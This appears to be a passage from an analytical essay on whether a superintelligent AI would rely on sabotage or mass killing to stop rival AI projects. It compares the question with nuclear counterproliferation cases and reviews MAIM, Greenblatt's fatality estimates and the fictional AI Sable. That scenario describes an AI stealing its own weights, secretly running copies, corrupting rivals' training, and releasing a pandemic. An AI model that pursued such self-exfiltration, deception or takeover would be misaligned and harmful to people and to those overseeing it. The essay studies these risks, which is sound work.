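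The other major objection is that a damaged project would recover. MIRI thinks that cyberattacks would probably only slow a rival down, because developers can restore a version saved before the damage. It cites war games in which players representing the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. War games are weak evidence, since the people who run them decide how much damage an attack does, and MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild data centers or move the training elsewhere.

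The scale of the AI industry makes an attack harder still. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he had earlier with two colleagues at RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, an attack broad enough to stop a superpower's AI development would require the mass killing that, according to the precedent argument, an attacker could avoid.

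Mazarr and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also doubted that the threat of sabotage would persuade anyone to stop. They argued that a country loses its program whether it halts the program or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage would take money and time from research and slow the project even if no attack came. This is a reasonable point about delay. Stuxnet and the killings of nuclear scientists placed a similar burden on Iran, which kept enriching uranium throughout.

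Current AI projects look vulnerable. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a report that found the best American AI data centers open to both spying and relatively cheap sabotage. But owners can respond, as nuclear states did after 1981. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists concealment, hardening, active defenses and duplicate facilities among the possible protections, but warns that they would be expensive and that an attacker could choose whatever weak point remained. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it, which would reduce the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

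### The danger of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American AI project. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China might prefer the chance of American domination to the chance of nuclear war. Mazarr worries more about an attack made by mistake, and he and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". With no obvious moment of danger, each government would watch the other's progress nervously and might misread it.

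Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself. Governments would have the same fears, and the same reasons to strike early, if nobody had proposed MAIM. Clear warnings and limited measures that escalate in steps should give them something to try before war. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, but it does not show that anyone could stop a superpower's AI program at an acceptable risk. The United States never attacked the Soviet nuclear program, even when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

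*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by researchers at RAND, rates the overall probability of war over AI as low. It finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, than to prevent someone else from gaining a monopoly. Governments apparently have not decided what they would do. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

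Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people saw missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Iran's strikes in March 2026 weakened that norm, but Iran was already at war, and it hit commercial sites in two small countries without nuclear weapons. Nobody has tested how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its most important AI project.

MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders can monitor both better than they can monitor research, but a line there would delay many harmless uses of AI. The suggestion fits the nuclear record, in which early attacks caused the most delay.

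### The nearest nuclear case

AI development resembles different nuclear cases at different stages.

| Stage | What an attacker would face | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | A few factories that take years to replace | Heavy water from Vemork |
| Training the model | Several large sites full of interchangeable machines | Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 |
| After training | A file that its owner can copy and hide | Iran's enriched uranium, if it could be copied |

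Germany depended on Vemork only because its physicists had chosen a reactor design that needed heavy water. Similarly, AI developers depend on TSMC and ASML because current AI development needs enormous numbers of the best chips. Mazarr expects that reaching superintelligence will involve new training methods and more varied hardware. If so, developers could become less dependent on those two companies, as Germany would have been less dependent on Vemork if its physicists had purified their graphite.

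The training stage of AI development has much in common with Iran's nuclear program just before the strikes of June 2025. Both involve several major sites, many trained people, and an uncertain number of machines outside the known facilities. AI data centers are more exposed than Fordow was, but they belong to several companies in more than one country, so defeating a single government would not stop the work. Two of those countries, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have to fear retaliation, as American planners did when they considered attacking the Soviet Union.

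The late stages of a program matter most for the precedent argument, because the rival AI would appear after somebody had already built a superintelligence. By then people would have the skills, the chips and probably saved versions of earlier models. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are therefore poor guides, because neither country had yet made what it was trying to make. Iran is a better guide. Two bombing campaigns there delayed its program, but the length of the delay is uncertain.

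So premise 2 holds fairly well for delaying AI development, but much less well for preventing it permanently. Large data centers and chip factories are at least as vulnerable as reactors, and the factories would take years to replace. But destroying a building does not remove copies of a model kept elsewhere. An attacker who could not find every copy would have to control the chips needed to run them. That would mean tracking millions of chips in thousands of buildings until they wore out, and making sure nobody opened a new chip factory. The closest nuclear precedent, the inspection of Iraq after 1991, covered only one country and still required access to all of it.

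## How a superintelligence's position differs from that of a state

A superintelligence could perhaps inspect the whole world, which no government has ever done, and track millions of chips in thousands of buildings for decades, which no government could do. Premise 3 of the precedent argument is that a superintelligence would be at least as able as states, and premise 4 is that it would choose the less lethal means where these suffice. Both premises depend on how much the AI still needs people. Like a state, an AI that relies on power stations and chip factories with human staff has things it must not lose. If it had its own robots and factories, it could do without human workers, which no state has ever been able to do.

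### Which limits would still apply

Four limits on states recur in the nuclear cases. The table compares each with the likely situation of an AI before and after it has its own industry.

| Limit on states | Example | AI that needs human industry | AI with its own industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor intelligence | Iraqi sites that American planners missed in 1991 | Knows much about connected computers, little about isolated ones | Could put sensors everywhere |
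| Slow repetition | About two years between the two Stuxnet attacks | Many copies can work at once, but physical tests take time | Only physical tests take time |
| Fear of retaliation | North Korean artillery in range of Seoul | People could destroy its data centers | People could do it little harm |
| Loss of access | Iran's exclusion of inspectors | People could disconnect it | Could enter by force |

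A superintelligence's biggest advantage over states would probably be in gathering and analyzing intelligence. If companies and ministries used it for their daily work, it would learn about many projects from the inside. It could also read everything it obtained, while human agencies have too few analysts to do so. But better reasoning would not make up for missing evidence. If a workshop had no cameras for six months and its owner kept no records on a connected computer, the AI might need an on-site inspection to find out what the workshop had made.

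A superintelligence's ability to run many copies of itself could matter as much as its intelligence. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources, and would have the advantage if they worked together against us. A state needs years to replace a skilled saboteur, whereas an AI can copy a skilled system as soon as it has chips to run the copy. It could therefore attack a hundred projects at once and use what it learned from each against the others.

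Having many copies working at once would also help a superintelligence break into software. Maintainers have to write and test a fix for each flaw, and users then have to install it. An AI that found flaws faster than people could fix them would have a growing number of ways in. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but if that share stayed the same, doubling the number of known flaws would double the number exploited.

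The attackers at Natanz had to learn how to break centrifuges as well as find a way in. An AI project would often be an easier target, because much of what makes it valuable is information. Slayton thinks cyberspace does favor the attacker when the goal is to steal information, and a superintelligence could alter a rival's training data or code without understanding any machinery. Developers can restore a version saved before the damage, as MIRI points out, but only if they notice the damage. If it is subtle, later saved versions will contain it too.

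A hidden AI would have less authority than a state. Inspectors got into Iraqi buildings after 1991 because the Security Council had demanded it and American aircraft were nearby. A hidden AI could not make such a demand. It could hire people who did not know whom they were working for, or encourage governments to ban other AI projects, a policy some people already want for their own safety. It would also have to avoid exposure, since its victims could cut it off, as Iran cut off Stuxnet's operators in 2010. Copies in other countries would make disconnection less damaging, but each would still depend on someone for chips and electricity.

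Premise 3 is therefore plausible for an AI with its own industry but doubtful for one without it, because a system could be better than any human at every kind of thinking and still be unable to get into a locked building.

### An AI that still needs people

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI would probably doom itself if it killed everyone in a world anything like today's. People run the power plants that supply its electricity, and they make replacements for the many parts of the grid that break. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and only engineers who learned on the job have many of the skills needed to make new ones.

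An AI might work out how to do all this alone, but AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still cannot make chips. The AI could practice first, but people would notice it running a chip factory or an electric grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or coerce skilled workers, but it would need the cooperation of a large group spread around the world.

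Some nuclear programs had another country's drawings and still needed years to build a bomb. This supports the point about untested skills, though it also shows that a determined organization can learn them. A reader of the AI Impacts article objects that it contains no serious discussion of how an AI would try to solve these problems. The reader argues that the article shows only that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how long it would need them.

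An AI's practice at running industry might also attract less attention than AI Impacts expects. Manufacturers want to automate factories to lower their costs. If they put AI in charge of chip plants and power stations for the same reason, it can learn to run them with their approval. The AI also wouldn't have to preserve the whole economy. Existing chips would wear out gradually, so an AI that could keep them powered might have enough time to learn how to make more.

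Until then, an AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a weaker reason to spare any particular person. Chip engineers and grid operators need farmers, doctors and truck drivers, who need others in turn, so the AI could not safely keep just a few specialists, though it might manage with far fewer than eight billion people.

This is also when rivals would be most dangerous to the AI, because its lead over the next project would be small and the people it relied on could build a competitor. Sabotage and persuasion would suit it well, since it would need people alive and would have much to lose from discovery. An AI in this position has the most in common with the states that used sabotage, and premise 4 is most plausible here.

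### Sabotage followed by a pandemic

A fictional part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that moves from sabotage to mass killing. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and secretly runs it on about 2,000 chips. It gathers money and human helpers for months, and then other companies' AI projects become its main concern.

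Sable deals with these rivals much as states have dealt with nuclear programs. It corrupts their training runs, sets researchers against their employers, creates scandals and introduces small flaws into chip manufacturing. But some military laboratories keep their computers off outside networks, and Sable cannot reach them. It wants to weaken human control without losing the industry it still needs, so it causes a pandemic in which it can influence who survives.

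After six months, a tenth of the world's people are dead, and AI researchers have died in disproportionate numbers. Every AI chip in the world is running a smaller model that Sable designed to find treatments, so none is free to train a competitor. Robots take over the jobs of the dead. About three years after it first appeared, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. When it no longer needs the remaining people, it kills them, either deliberately or through side effects such as the heat from its industry.

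Yudkowsky and Soares present the story's details as illustration and only its ending as a prediction. They compare this to predicting that you will lose to a chess program without knowing which moves it will make. The story is therefore not evidence that sabotage would fail, but it shows how an AI could use the less lethal means first, as premise 4 expects, and abandon them because they were not enough. Sable's sabotage works against most of its rivals, but Sable needs to stop all of them.

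Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it causes the pandemic. It kills because it is too weak either to get into a few laboratories or to ignore what they might build. The precedent argument concerns a superintelligence, so if events went as in the story, they would not refute its conclusion, but they would show that the mass killing could come earlier, from an AI that does not meet premise 3.

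The laboratories' isolation may be less of an obstacle to Sable than the story requires. Natanz had no internet connection either, and Stuxnet got in on contractors' equipment. If Sable can put flaws into chips at the factory, some of those chips could end up in military computers. The pandemic might not stop a secret laboratory, since its staff might isolate themselves and keep working, and a frightened government might give the project more money.

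A pandemic could also fail or expose the AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin examines that scenario, in which misaligned AIs take over and release a biological weapon. He argues that with enough early-warning systems, no such weapon could spread through the whole population undetected, and that a world with technology as advanced as the scenario assumes could also build much better defenses against disease. His argument depends on people building those defenses and on their not being controlled by an AI that wants to defeat them.

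### Watching people or killing them

An AI that no longer needed people but still wanted to stop them from building a rival could watch them or kill them. In a 2022 online debate about AI takeover, one side thought that watching them would use almost none of the AI's resources. A ruling AI could assign many small, superintelligent police drones to each person to restrain anyone who tried something dangerous, and it could build controls into every computer and robot. It might not need to watch people at all, because it could have so much more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth that it would easily defeat any AI that people trained.

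An AI that had spread through the solar system could easily support the drones. Suppose it assigned 100 to each of eight billion people, and each drone weighed a kilogram and used a kilowatt. Together they would weigh less than a billionth as much as the asteroid belt and use about two trillionths of the sun's output. But they would use about forty times as much power as humanity does today. An AI that had only the Earth's present power stations could not run them, so this method would not be available when rivals worried it most.

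The other side in the debate agreed that the difference in resources would be enormous but did not think it settled the matter. An army of a billion soldiers can treat a hundred enemy soldiers as barely a nuisance, but nobody knows whether an AI with a trillion times a rival's computing power could do the same, because nobody has seen a fight between minds of very different power. This side also argued that it only had to show that managing the threat would take noticeably more effort than killing everybody, not that the rival could win. The difference could be many orders of magnitude even if both efforts were small.

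The participants also discussed how long the AI would have to keep watch. Given enough time, an unusually gifted person might work out in his head how to build an AI and run it somewhere the drones did not monitor. The sun will last about five billion more years, and one participant thought life might continue somewhere for 10^36 years.

If the yearly risk of missing a rival stayed constant, it could be no more than about one in 500 billion to give a 99 percent chance that no rival appears in five billion years. A risk of one in a million a year would be lower than any inspector achieves, but it would still let about 5,000 rivals through over that period.

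If the AI keeps improving, the chance that a rival ever gets through can stay small. For example, if the risk started at one in a million a year and halved every century, the total would be only about 0.02 percent. A ruling AI would be well placed to lower the risk, since it could study every attempt and control what people could build. States never had that advantage for long, because the governments they opposed were learning too.

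The damage from missing a rival would also fall if the first AI spread beyond Earth. A rival built on Earth today could copy itself into data centers around the world. One built after the first AI had settled other stars would begin with a few computers in a place whose loss the first AI could perhaps survive. The exception would be a weapon that let even a very weak attacker destroy everything. One participant mentioned vacuum collapse, a speculative event in which empty space changes into a more stable state and the change destroys everything it reaches. If a lone rival could cause that, missing it once could destroy both AIs. Present science gives little reason to expect that anyone could cause it.

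For an AI that is completely indifferent to people, the second side has the better argument. Such an AI would have no reason to spend two trillionths of the sun's output on guarding people if killing them took less energy. However, it might have to watch for rivals even if everyone were dead, because its own police drones would be superintelligent and some might develop other goals. If it already had to monitor every powerful machine in its territory, monitoring people too would take little extra energy. An indifferent AI would still have no reason to spend that energy unless killing people took more.

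### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many of the people now alive would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses about 50 percent in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He separates three causes of death.

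| Cause | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
| Killing helps the AIs take or keep power | Not given; 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |
| The AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |

The figures for taking or keeping power apply only if industry has not already caused extinction. Killing people to stop them from building a rival AI is part of taking or keeping power, so even if premises 1 to 4 were all true, the precedent argument would rule out at most one of Greenblatt's three causes. If the third cause kills about 6 percent of people in expectation, and each cause affects those who survive the others, removing the second would lower expected deaths from about 50 percent to about 34 percent, leaving most of the danger in his estimate.

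Greenblatt is less worried than Soares about industry because the AIs could easily keep people alive by building shelters and moving people into them before the oceans became too hot. He thinks this would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The commenter thought the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

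With so little at stake for the AIs, even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for them to spare us. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that they would have such a wish. Some of it could come from training, which might leave them caring a little about people. He thinks more of it could come from trade, since other civilizations might reward the AIs for sparing us. These might be aliens the AIs meet later, or beings they could never contact but whose preferences they could predict. Even if the AIs had this wish, he gives a 20 percent chance that it would not be enough, for instance because they were impatient or racing one another.

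The same shelters could help a superintelligence prevent rival AIs. People living in them without chips or factories would have few chances to build one, and guarding a few sites would be easier than monitoring people everywhere. Under the precedent argument, this would be a success because nobody would have to die, although few people would choose to live that way.

Critics dispute almost every step of this argument. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader compares an AI that cares slightly about people to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise want people to survive and still prefer one more galaxy every time it had to choose. Greenblatt answers that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources,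 however much that fraction could buy. People often care in this way, and even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

Greenblatt's distinction is sound, but it does not show that an AI would care in the way his argument requires. His critics think this kind of caring is peculiar to humans and that training is unlikely to reproduce it. He thinks it could arise by default, even if developers do only as much alignment work as is good for business. A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These are all guesses about what training would produce, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

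Greenblatt became less optimistic after further thought. He estimated a roughly 35 percent chance that the AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He also estimated a roughly 35 percent chance that industrial growth would kill most people, which was higher than he had first thought.

Another objection is that an outcome in which about half of people die would be unstable. People would resist if they saw the oceans starting to boil. Either they would stop the AI before many had died, or it would defeat them and have a reason to kill the survivors. Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average that includes many scenarios in which nearly everyone lives or nearly everyone dies, so this objection applies mainly to the scenarios in between. The shelters partly answer it, since people inside them could do little to resist.

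### Whether killing helps a takeover

The disagreement most relevant to premise 4 is about Greenblatt's second cause, which several readers thought he had underestimated. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI, and that once it had enough robots, killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plan simpler and more certain. Greenblatt had compared an AI takeover to human coups, which often kill few people. His critics replied that coup leaders need a population to govern and foreign trading partners, and an AI would need neither.

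Greenblatt accepted some of the difference but rejected the conclusion. He argued that mass killing before an AI was secure would provoke a much stronger response from people and make the outcome less predictable, when the AI could instead keep gaining power quietly. Once it was secure, killing people would hardly improve its chances. He pointed to *AI 2027*, in which the AIs have practically won by the time they kill anyone. Sparing people might also help an AI keep human allies during the transition.

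His argument works best for a single AI with plenty of time. Another reader pointed out that if several misaligned AIs were competing, each would have to fear that another would act first, which would make a risky early plan more attractive. This reader worried that an AI might deliberately start a nuclear war. Greenblatt thought such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of the world's people, but accepted that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes mass killing by one of them more likely.

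In the late 1940s, American officials felt pressure to act soon because their nuclear lead was temporary. A lone AI that grew stronger every month would instead have good reason to wait. But if a second project was about to succeed, the AI's lead would be temporary too. It would then have reason to stop its rivals quickly, which would make slow and gentle methods less suitable.

### The reasons for restraint

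States had four reasons to spare populations: they thought mass killing was unnecessary, feared retaliation, expected it to fail or take too many resources, or thought it was wrong. An indifferent AI that still depended on people would have the second and third reasons, because it could lose its data centers in a war and could not run the economy alone. Like the Truman administration, it would probably hold back because an attack looked unlikely to work. But this restraint would last only until it had its own factories and defenses.

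After that, an indifferent AI would not fear retaliation or have moral objections. It might see no need to kill people, but that alone did not restrain states and would not restrain an AI. It would spare people only if that were the easiest course. States also accepted armed rivals they thought they could deter. A superintelligence might likewise tolerate a weak rival, or divide resources with a strong one, but people would then be safe only if one of the parties wanted them to be.

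An AI that cared slightly about people would have a weak version of the moral reason. Its concern could be enough for it to provide shelters or drones once it was secure. That concern would protect people much less during a takeover, when sparing them would lower the AI's chance of winning. If it valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything it could hope to gain, it would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of success by more than about one in a billion. Greenblatt himself says that extremely small motivations are unlikely to prevent many of these deaths.

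An AI that cared only slightly about people would choose gentler means during a takeover mainly if mass killing made success less likely, as Greenblatt thinks it often would. Ridgway and other American officials objected to a preventive war even when they feared what the Soviet Union would become. An AI would accept a real risk of losing to a rival in order to spare people only if its concern for them were far above one part in a billion and closer in strength to that of those officials.
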